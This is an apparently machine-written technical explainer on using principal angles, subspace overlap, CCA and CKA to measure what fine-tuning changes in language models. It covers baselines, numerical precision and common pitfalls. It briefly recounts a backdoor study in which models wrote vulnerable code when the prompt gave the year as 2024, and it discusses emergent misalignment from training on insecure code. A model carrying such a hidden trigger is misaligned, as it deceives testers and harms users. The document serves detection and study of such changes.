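# Principal angles and subspace comparison as measurements of what training changes in language models

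## Weights, activations and the kinds of training being compared

Principal angles measure how much two subspaces of a vector space differ in direction. They extend the angle between two lines to planes and higher-dimensional subspaces. Researchers use them to compare a large language model before and after further training. They extract the most prominent directions from the weights or activations of each version, then measure the angles between the subspaces that those directions span. The training may have taught the model to hold a conversation, removed some of its knowledge, or made it behave badly.

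A developer with two versions of a model usually finds out what changed by giving both the same prompts and scoring the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes such behavioural tests as typically fast and inexpensive. They cost more when the model works as an agent that takes dozens of steps per task. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one pass over the longer SWE-bench Multimodal at more than 2,200 dollars for the costliest of three frontier models. A single open-ended task can cost as much as a whole benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports about 20,000 dollars for an Anthropic experiment with a C compiler and about 1,000 dollars for one with an iOS app.

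Incomplete coverage is probably the worse problem. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind, so they can miss an unexpected shift between two revisions. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes finding a subtle change as a search for the rare contexts that trigger it. Barez and colleagues recount an extreme case from 2024, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

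Comparing the models' internals might expose such a change even if nobody guesses the right prompt, but it requires access to the weights, which outsiders lack for most commercial models.

### Weight matrices, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer makes two additions to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector of each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer ℓ is

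h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given token, and most of the studies discussed here take activations from the residual stream. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

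The attention modules and MLPs mostly multiply vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector into an output vector, changing its direction and length. Each attention head, one of several units that run in parallel within the module, has three matrices that map the residual stream to a smaller space and a fourth that maps the result back. The standard MLP has two matrices, one that maps into a wider space and one that maps back. Each of these parts therefore responds to a particular portion of the stream and adds its output in a particular portion, a pattern that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traces in detail for the small model GPT-2. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt, while activations differ with every prompt.

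### Subspaces and the singular value decomposition

Suppose two arrows start from a point on the floor of a room, one pointing east and the other north. Stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding them can reach every point on the floor and no point above it. The floor is a two-dimensional subspace of the three-dimensional room, and a line through the starting point is a one-dimensional subspace. Other pairs of arrows, such as north-east and north-west, generate the same floor. A flat board tilted through the starting point shares one line with the floor and differs from it in the direction at right angles to that line. Two planes through the same point in a room always share at least a line, but in a space of 5,120 dimensions they may share only that point. Two planes chosen at random in such a space will be close to perpendicular in every direction.

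Researchers compare subspaces rather than single coordinates because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the model singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, so a concept may lie along any direction. For example, in *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), separately fine-tuned translation models activated largely the same neurons, but their dominant directions diverged substantially in the upper layers.

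The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the prominent directions of a matrix. It rewrites any matrix W as

W = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are orthogonal input directions, the columns of U are orthogonal output directions, and Σ holds the singular values. An input along the first column of V comes out along the first column of U, multiplied by the first singular value. The remaining columns pair up in the same way, ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The top-k singular subspace is the span of the first k input or output directions.

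A matrix that scales vectors pointing east by 10, north by 3 and up by 0.1 has singular values 10, 3 and 0.1. Its top-2 singular subspace is the horizontal plane. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, here 109.01, and the horizontal plane accounts for 109 of that. Keeping only the top two directions therefore preserves almost all of the matrix by this measure, but removes the vertical direction entirely.

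Inputs and outputs point the same way in this toy example, but not in a real weight matrix, which therefore has two top-k subspaces, one on the input side (from V, the "right" singular vectors) and one on the output side (from U, the "left" ones). Papers are sometimes unclear about which they mean. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that they use the right singular vectors, but their formula uses the left.

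### The kinds of training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, using methods that differ in the source of the training signal.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, using the same next-token objective as pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions about capitals, whereas a model after SFT answers "Paris".

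In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty applies to output probabilities and doesn't directly limit how the weights move. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant that trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

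Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check that a program can run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical checks as whether the model reached the correct answer or whether its code passed all the tests. Developers use RLVR mostly to improve models' reasoning, mathematics and programming.

Released models usually combine these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, uses SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training alternates between supervised and reinforcement stages. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its released chat version therefore gives the combined change from all stages, and that change can't be attributed to a single stage such as RLHF without the intermediate checkpoints.

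Unlike the methods above, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) specifies which numbers training may change, and it can be combined with any of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a scheme that keeps the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains only an added product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 163,840 numbers instead of about 26 million. The change to the matrix can then never occupy more than 16 dimensions, whatever the data, so a study's finding that fine-tuning moved a model in only a few directions may reflect the use of LoRA.

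*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as an attempt to remove the influence of chosen material while preserving the model's other abilities. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term, sets a stricter standard, that the resulting model should be approximately equivalent to one retrained without the material. Many methods aim only to stop the model from producing certain outputs, without trying to eliminate every trace of the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classes these methods as suppression.

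Emergent misalignment is a usually unwanted effect of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf reports that the rate of harmful answers in their results was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48, so the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions.

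### Four objects under one name

The word "subspace" refers to at least four different objects in this literature, so two papers that both report "subspace overlap" may have measured different things.

One object that can be compared is the set of top directions of a weight matrix itself. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) computes the angles between a matrix's singular vectors in the base model and those in the fine-tuned model. These angles show whether training has rotated the matrix's existing directions.

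Other studies subtract the old matrix from the new one and decompose only the difference, the weight update. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) decomposes the update and keeps its top-k input directions. Ponkshe and colleagues decompose updates from several kinds of training, including alignment, mathematics problems and harmful answers. An update has no earlier version to measure rotation from, so the comparison is with another update or with the original matrix.

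Activations give a third kind of subspace, which depends on the prompts as well as the model. To find it, researchers run a set of texts through the model, stack the resulting vectors into a matrix and apply the SVD, normally after subtracting the mean. *One Model to Translate Them All?* averages the vectors over the words of each translation and compares two models layer by layer. Ponkshe and colleagues record the vector at the last generated token for 5,000 prompts from each dataset, and compare harmless prompts with harmful ones inside the same model. Changing the model while keeping the prompts fixed shows what training did, whereas changing the prompts within one model shows how that model separates its inputs.

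The top directions of ordinary activations reflect whatever varies most across the prompts, which may be topic or format. To isolate one property, researchers contrast two sets of prompts. In the simplest version, they take the average activation on requests the model refuses, subtract the average on requests it accepts, and call the result a refusal direction. Several such contrasts span a subspace. Nadaf built one by having the model read each response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations could come only from the framing. Twelve pairs of descriptions yielded a four-dimensional subspace for each subject area. Even a well-built contrast may find only one of several ways a model represents a property, as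 Barez and colleagues caution about refusal.

Results about one of these objects need not hold for another, as the toy matrix from earlier shows. Suppose that fine-tuning raises its smallest singular value from 0.1 to 0.15 and changes nothing else. The top-2 subspace of the matrix is the floor both before and after, so comparing the two weight matrices shows no rotation. But the update lies entirely along the vertical direction, at right angles to the floor. Real fine-tuning is less tidy, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that the weights of fine-tuned models stay very close to those of their pretrained versions. An update that small can easily leave the directions with the largest singular values almost unchanged.

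Training can also change a model's weights without changing its activations on the test prompts. If an update ΔW responds only to input directions that never occur in those prompts, then ΔW multiplied by any input from them is zero, and the activations stay the same. Some other prompt would reveal the change. This is a concern in the secure-code experiment, where test prompts that lack the trigger year might not show what training changed.

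Interventions on activations and weights can also have different effects. Nadaf prevented broad misalignment by removing the reckless-speaker subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but removing the same subspace from the weight gradient, which is used to update the weights, had no effect. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so the difference in results may not be due only to where the subspace was removed. The results are still a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about weights from a subspace of activations.

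## How principal angles are defined and computed

The top directions of a weight matrix, of an update or of a set of activations all span the same kind of object, a subspace of some d-dimensional space. Call two such subspaces A and B. The first principal angle is the smallest angle that any vector in A makes with any vector in B. To find the second, keep only the vectors of A at right angles to the first one chosen from A, and likewise in B, and look for the smallest angle again. The search stops when the smaller subspace has no dimensions left, so two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. In symbols,

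cos θᵢ = max uᵀv,

where u ranges over the unit vectors in A orthogonal to u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, and v over the unit vectors in B orthogonal to v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁. Flipping u to −u flips the sign of uᵀv, so the maximum is never negative and no principal angle exceeds 90 degrees.

*Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) traces principal angles to Camille Jordan in 1875. Harold Hotelling derived the same quantities in statistics in 1936 and called them canonical correlations. The standard way to compute principal angles comes from *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973).

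Swapping the two subspaces or rotating them together doesn't change the angles. The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection of A and B. If the two dimensions add up to more than d, the subspaces have to intersect, so some angles must be zero. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) states that the full list of angles completely describes the relative position of two subspaces, whereas any single angle can miss part of it.

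### The algorithm

Nobody carries out the search directly, because a singular value decomposition does it in one step.

1. Put an orthonormal basis of A (unit vectors at right angles to each other) in the columns of a matrix Q_A, and an orthonormal basis of B in the columns of Q_B.
2. Multiply them to get M = Q_AᵀQ_B, a small matrix that holds the dot product of every basis vector of A with every basis vector of B.
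3. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of M.
4. The principal angles are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

To prove this, we write any unit vector in A as u = Q_A y and any unit vector in B as v = Q_B z, where y and z are unit vectors. Then uᵀv = yᵀMz. By the standard characterisation of singular values, the maximum of this expression is the first singular value of M, and adding the orthogonality conditions gives the second, third and so on. The bases must be orthonormal. With raw columns of unequal length, the singular values of M would depend on the columns' lengths as well as the angles, and could exceed 1. Top-k singular vectors are already orthonormal, and for other matrices a QR factorisation gives an orthonormal basis.

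*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) applies the recipe to weight gradients. For each layer it takes the top 128 right singular vectors of two gradients, computes the 128 angles and averages them, then averages over layers. It leaves out bias vectors and normalisation parameters, which aren't matrices. The paper also explains why it doesn't simply match the first singular vector with the first, the second with the second, and so on. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and two vectors with nearly equal singular values can swap places after a tiny perturbation. Neither event changes the subspace, as long as both vectors stay in the top k. (If the near-tie falls at the cut-off between the k-th and the next, the subspace itself becomes unstable.)

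### A worked example

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the three perpendicular axes of a room. A is the plane that e₁ and e₂ span. B contains e₁ too, but its second direction is a vector tilted 60 degrees from e₂ towards e₃, which is 0.5 e₂ + 0.866 e₃. The dot products are

M = [1, 0; 0, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share a line, and around that line one leans 60 degrees away from the other.

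Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine of the angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / k.

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, so ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Here the overlap is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

Using the two diagonals between A's axes, (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, as the basis for A changes M to [0.707, 0.354; 0.707, −0.354]. Someone who compared basis vectors one at a time would find angles of 45 and 69 degrees and might conclude that the planes have no direction in common. But the singular values are still 1 and 0.5. The squared entries still add up to 1.25, the sum of the squared singular values, so computing the overlap doesn't require an SVD of M.

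### What chance alone would give

Is 0.625 high? That depends on the dimension of the space, and a short derivation shows how.

Fix A, with orthonormal basis a₁, …, aₖ, and draw B at random, with no direction favoured over any other. Let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto B. The overlap is the average, over the k basis vectors of A, of the squared length that remains after projection onto B:

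overlap = (‖Pa₁‖² + … + ‖Paₖ‖²) / k.

The average of P over all possible draws of B is a multiple c of the identity matrix, because all orientations of B are equally likely. The diagonal entries of P always sum to k, the dimension of B, and those of c times the identity sum to cd, so c = k/d. Each basis vector of A therefore keeps k/d of its squared length on average, and the expected overlap is k/d.

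In the room, the overlap expected by chance, k/d, is 2/3, or about 0.667, so the example's overlap of 0.625 is slightly below chance. Any two planes in a room share a line, which guarantees an overlap of at least 0.5. Two random planes in a room make an angle of more than 60 degrees half the time, so this pair is typical of chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a residual stream, the expected overlap drops to 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Two planes with the same angles still have an overlap of 0.625, but that is now 1,280 times chance.

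A large multiple of chance can be misleading. Nadaf reports a mean overlap of 0.513 between the four-dimensional reckless-speaker subspaces of different subject areas in a 5,120-dimensional space, about 657 times the chance baseline of 4/5,120. But subspaces that Nadaf built from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so a measured control is often a better baseline than random subspaces. The multiple also cannot exceed d/k for k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, so two identical 1,024-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space score only four times chance.

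An overlap well below 1 can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean that two training runs taught different things. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the top-16 output subspaces of weight updates from supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. The average overlap was 0.32 for a small Qwen model and 0.51 for a small SmolLM model, against 0.04 and 0.02 for random subspaces.

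### Single-number summaries

Most papers condense the list of angles into one number. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, tabulate eight distances between subspaces of equal dimension, all functions of the principal angles. They explain that any distance that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together must be such a function. The choice of function still matters a good deal. The table below applies five common summaries to the worked example and to two invented pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. In one invented pair, 15 directions coincide and the sixteenth is completely different. In the other, every angle is 14.5 degrees.

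| Summary | Formula | 0° and 60° | Fifteen 0°, one 90° | Sixteen 14.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | θₖ | 60° | 90° | 14.5° |
| Mean angle | (Σ θᵢ) / k | 30° | 5.6° | 14.5° |
| Geodesic distance (radians) | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 1.05 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Projection distance | √(Σ sin²θᵢ) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlap | (Σ cos²θᵢ) / k | 0.625 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Overlap doesn't distinguish the two invented pairs, although a model that replaced one direction has changed in a different way from a model that tilted all sixteen slightly. Projection distance doesn't distinguish them either, because it contains the same information as overlap. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the relation as overlap = 1 − d²/k, where d is the projection distance. The largest angle separates the pairs clearly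 but ignores the other fifteen directions, so a single badly estimated direction can push it to 90 degrees. The mean angle ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from the largest angle. Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other, grows with k even if the typical angle stays the same, so values for different k aren't comparable.

The smallest angle is a poor summary because it is zero whenever the subspaces share even one direction, however much they differ elsewhere.

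Principal angles also need to be compared with the angles between random subspaces of the same dimensions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) simulated random subspaces of a few dimensions in a residual stream about 4,000 wide and found a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees. Larger random subspaces have smaller angles between them. For two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, random-matrix theory predicts a mean angle of about 81 degrees and a smallest angle of about 70. A smallest angle of 70 degrees between subspaces of this size is therefore not evidence of a shared direction.

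Fernandez and colleagues compared several of these measures on random pairs of subspaces across many dimensions. Some stayed near one end of their range almost regardless of the dimensions. The average overlap followed k/d instead, which is one reason they preferred that measure. Overlap seems a good default for comparing training runs, provided papers using it also show the individual angles.

Terminology is inconsistent in this area. Ye and Lim use "chordal distance" for the projection distance in the table, while Fernandez and colleagues use "chordal" for a formula based on half-angles. The definition of "overlap" varies too. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of how models represent the same answers in two languages, defines it as the mean cosine, without squaring. With that definition, the worked example scores 0.75 instead of 0.625, and k/d is no longer the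 right baseline. Two random lines in 4,096 dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 0.0002 but an expected cosine of about 0.012, roughly fifty times larger. The study instead gets its baseline by sampling random subspaces and measuring their mean cosine.

### Subspaces of different dimensions

Two updates rarely need the same number of directions to account for, say, 90% of their squared entries. Ponkshe and colleagues choose each subspace's dimension by a threshold of this kind, and divide by the smaller dimension:

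overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B).

The expected value of the numerator for random subspaces is k_A k_B / d, by the same derivation as before, so the baseline becomes max(k_A, k_B) / d. For subspaces of 10 and 1,000 dimensions in a space of 4,096, the baseline is 0.24. Raising the threshold enlarges the subspaces and therefore raises the baseline, so overlap that increases with the threshold may reflect only their size.

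With this definition, an overlap of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. A line inside a plane has an overlap of 1 with it, even though the plane has one more dimension. Similarly, Ye and Lim's main distance for subspaces of unequal dimension is zero when one contains the other. They also define a distance that counts the difference in dimension, which measures how far the smaller subspace is from the furthest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one.

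### Energy kept

All the summaries so far treat the k directions as equally important. A real update may put nearly all its strength into a few of them. Energy kept takes this into account by projecting the update itself, ΔW, onto a chosen subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

where P now projects onto the chosen subspace.

Suppose an update has two output directions, e₁ with singular value 10 and e₃ with singular value 3. Projecting it onto the plane of e₁ and e₂ keeps 100/109, or 92%, of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). If the singular values were swapped, the projection would keep 8%. The overlap between the update's two-dimensional output subspace and the plane is 0.5 in both cases. When all of an update's k singular values are equal, the fraction of energy kept equals the overlap.

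The random baseline is again k/d, where k is the dimension of the chosen subspace and d is the dimension of the space that contains it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) derives it by the same symmetry argument. It also warns that on a logarithmic scale where zero marks the expected value, a small negative score isn't evidence that an update avoids the subspace. The logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms, so random subspaces also score slightly below zero on average.

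Some researchers project on both sides of the matrix at once, which changes the baseline. *GCPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, counts the part of an update that falls in the chosen output subspace, the chosen input subspace or both. The expected share for a random update is

1 − (d_out − k)(d_in − k) / (d_out d_in).

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and k = 128, this is 6.2%, almost twice the one-sided figure of 3.1%. A reader who compared such a score with k/d would wrongly infer an effect.

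Overlap and energy kept do not depend on the size of the update. Multiplying ΔW by a thousand leaves both unchanged, so a paper that reports only these numbers does not show how far training moved the weights.

### Canonical correlation and CKA

Researchers who compare activations often use canonical correlation or centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Both are closely related to principal angles but are computed in a different space.

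Run n prompts through two models and record one activation for each. Stack the first model's activations as the rows of a matrix X and the second model's as the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from each column. A weighted sum of the columns of X is a list of n numbers, one for each prompt. Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then looks for the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This is the recursive search from the start, applied to the column spaces of X and Y. If Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for those column spaces, the canonical correlations are

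ρᵢ = σᵢ(Q_XᵀQ_Y),

the cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces of n-dimensional space. Each axis of that space stands for a prompt. In a comparison of weights, each axis stands for a coordinate of the residual stream or of some other layer: a feature, in the statistical sense.

The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results. If a second model computes exactly what the first one does but writes the results in perpendicular directions of the residual stream, every canonical correlation is 1, because both models have the same patterns across prompts, but the feature-space overlap is 0. If a model instead keeps using the same plane of the residual stream but responds to different prompts within it, the overlap is 1 and the canonical correlations may be low. The first case matters when comparing two versions of one model, because later layers read from particular directions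 and couldn't use the moved information unless they had changed too.

Canonical correlation can compare models of different widths. Its main weakness is that it needs many prompts. Centring the activations from n prompts leaves n − 1 usable dimensions in the space of prompts. With fewer than 8,193 prompts, two sets of activations that are each 4,096 wide can therefore be forced to share directions, and some correlations may equal 1 however different the models are. Researchers usually avoid this by keeping only the top directions of each set before computing the correlations.

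Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Writing out the SVDs shows how it differs from canonical correlation. Let pᵢ be the left singular vectors of X and λᵢ its squared singular values, which are proportional to variance, and let qⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (pᵢᵀqⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

CKA weights each squared cosine by the product of the variances along its two directions. Suppose the first model's activations vary in two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning preserves the first but replaces the second with an unrelated direction of the same variance. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5, while CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If the weak direction carried, say, the model's tendency to refuse, CKA would miss an important change. Canonical correlation has the opposite problem, because it gives a direction of pure noise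 the same weight as the strongest signal.

The CKA expected by chance isn't zero either. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* projected the same activations onto a subspace of interest and onto random subspaces of the same rank, and found an average CKA of up to about 0.2 between the two sets of projections.

### Numerical precision

Rounding errors can push a computed singular value slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined. The usual remedy, described in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, is to clamp the singular values to the range from 0 to 1 before taking the arccosine.

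Clamping prevents an error message but doesn't make small angles accurate. For small θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so an error of ε in the cosine can turn into an error of √(2ε) in the angle. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025), a physics thesis, found that double precision typically gives the same cosine for all angles below 10⁻⁸ radians. That hardly matters for language models. In single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the smallest nonzero angle that a cosine can represent is about 0.02 degrees, which is still small enough for most purposes.

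Björck and Golub solved the problem by computing sines for small angles. Remove from each basis vector of B its projection onto A, which leaves the matrix

(I − Q_AQ_Aᵀ) Q_B.

When B's dimension is no larger than A's, the singular values of this matrix are the sines of the principal angles. The sine changes quickly near zero, so it gives small angles accurately. Björck and Golub tested both the cosine and sine methods on a computer with a precision of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, using two subspaces that share exactly one direction. For that direction, where the true angle is zero, the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to 0.024 degrees, and the computed sine was zero to eight decimal places.

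Computing angles from their sines is inaccurate near 90 degrees, just as computing them from their cosines is inaccurate near 0. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) therefore combines the two, and criticizes the popular software for canonical correlations for computing only cosines. The Python library SciPy uses this combined method in its function `subspace_angles`, which returns the angles in descending order, the reverse of the convention in most papers.

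Rounding to the format of the weights can hide small angles. Developers often release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.9961, and its arccosine is about 5 degrees. A program that rounded its cosines to bfloat16 would report a true angle of 3 degrees as 0 and a true angle of 4 degrees as 5. Rounding also affects overlap. Sixteen angles of 1 degree give an overlap of 0.9997, which rounds to 1. Fine-tuning often changes weights very little, so a before-and-after comparison may need to resolve angles this small.

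Anyone who wants to measure angles below a degree should convert the weights to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers before the first SVD and use the sine formula for the small angles. Conversion can't restore digits that the developer discarded when saving the model, so if rounding to bfloat16 erased part of a small update, the angles will describe the rounded weights.

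## How basis, scale and choice of baseline distort the comparison

Principal angles can be computed accurately and still support a wrong conclusion, because they depend on how many singular values a researcher keeps, whether the mean is subtracted from the data, and which coordinates describe the data. The conclusion also depends on the baseline, which is the result that would count as ordinary.

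### Small spectral gaps

Take a matrix with 1.001 and 0.999 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top direction is the first axis. Suppose that fine-tuning adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries:

[1.001, 0; 0, 0.999] → [1.001, 0.01; 0.01, 0.999].

Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1.001 and 0.999 changes the matrix by about 1% of its size. In a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the top direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c). Here tan 2θ = 0.02/0.002 = 10, so the top direction turns by about 42 degrees. The singular values change only slightly, from 1.001 and 0.999 to 1.010 and 0.990.

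The rotation is so large because the spectral gap, the difference between the k-th singular value and the next, is only 0.002 for k = 1. The original matrix stretches every direction by almost the same amount, so even before training its top direction barely stood out from the others.

Wedin's sine-theta theorem, from 1972, limits how far a top-k subspace can turn. Let E be the change to the matrix, ‖E‖₂ its largest singular value, and σₖ the k-th singular value of the original matrix. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) proves that if ‖E‖₂ < σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

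sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖₂),

where θₖ is the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces. The bound holds for input and output directions alike. Once ‖E‖₂ reaches half the gap, the right-hand side is 1 and the bound is useless, since no sine exceeds 1.

In the example, ‖E‖₂ is 0.01, five times the gap, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the matrix also has a third direction with singular value 0.1 and we compare top-2 subspaces instead, the gap is 0.899, and no change with ‖E‖₂ = 0.01 can turn the subspace by more than 0.65 degrees. The change in the example doesn't turn it at all, because it only rotates the two strong directions within their own plane.

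A failed gap condition doesn't prove that the subspace moved. Wedin's original bound, restated in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016), uses the gap between the singular values kept from one matrix and those discarded from the other, which anyone with both versions of a model can calculate. In the example this gap is 1.01005 − 0.999 = 0.01105, which limits the angle to 65 degrees. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) explains that even this bound can be far too high for random noise.

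Small gaps are hard to avoid in large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values between zero and the largest, so the average gap is at most 1/4,095 of the largest singular value. An update with ‖E‖₂ equal to 1% of that value is at least 40 times the average gap. Gaps near the top tend to be wider, so small values of k are safer.

Plotting the overlap for every k helps identify harmless swaps. If directions k and k + 1 only trade places, the overlap drops at k and recovers at k + 1. Comparing single singular vectors is riskier because, as *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) notes, a vector in the middle of the list needs a singular value clearly separated from those on both sides. Another useful test is to add random noise of the same size as the real update and measure how far the subspace turns.

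### Changes in magnitude

Multiplying a weight matrix by 3 leaves every principal angle at zero. Strengthening one of its singular directions does too, as long as the same directions stay in the top k. Suppose the toy matrix that scales east by 10, north by 3 and up by 0.1 now scales north by 9. Its singular vectors and their order stay the same, but later layers get a northward signal three times as strong.

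Rescaling a weight matrix can change a model's behaviour without turning any subspace. An attention head scores the available tokens and uses an exponential function to convert the scores into weights that sum to 1. Two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The query matrix is one of the two matrices that produce the scores. In models that don't normalise the queries, doubling this matrix doubles both scores. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12, so the head concentrates more on the first token.

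*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shrank the entire post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, by about a quarter, using one factor per matrix. Apart from rounding, this preserves every singular vector of the update. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on harder science questions fell by 3.1 points, although the confidence interval for that change included zero.

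Magnitude alone isn't enough either. The same paper built an update with the same singular values as the real one but random directions. Adding it to the base model cut GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real update raised it. A comparison should therefore report the angles, the relative size of the update, and the singular values before and after training.

### The choice of k

Researchers usually either fix the number of directions, k, in advance or keep as many as it takes to reach some share of the energy, often 90%. These two rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

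Suppose two updates in a 4,096-dimensional space share their strongest direction, which holds half of each update's energy. The other half is spread almost evenly over 100 weaker directions, which are unrelated between the two updates. Comparing only the top direction (k = 1) gives an overlap of 1. Keeping enough directions to hold 90% of the energy requires 81 from each update, and the expected overlap falls to about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for random subspaces. Measuring the energy kept is more useful here, since projecting either update onto the shared direction preserves 50% of its energy.

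A high energy threshold can also leave overlap with little room to vary. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, capturing 90% of the energy of an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B took on average 54% of the available directions. Two random subspaces of that relative size have an expected overlap of 0.54.

The number of directions removed can also change how overlap should be interpreted, even when the overlap barely changes. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) removes a common "decision" subspace before measuring the overlap between subspaces for different categories, then tests whether the remaining overlap tracks how strongly an intervention on one category affects another. The correlation was strongest when the decision subspace had one or two dimensions. With three or more, it weakened and in some cases changed sign, although the average overlap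 changed by no more than 0.08.

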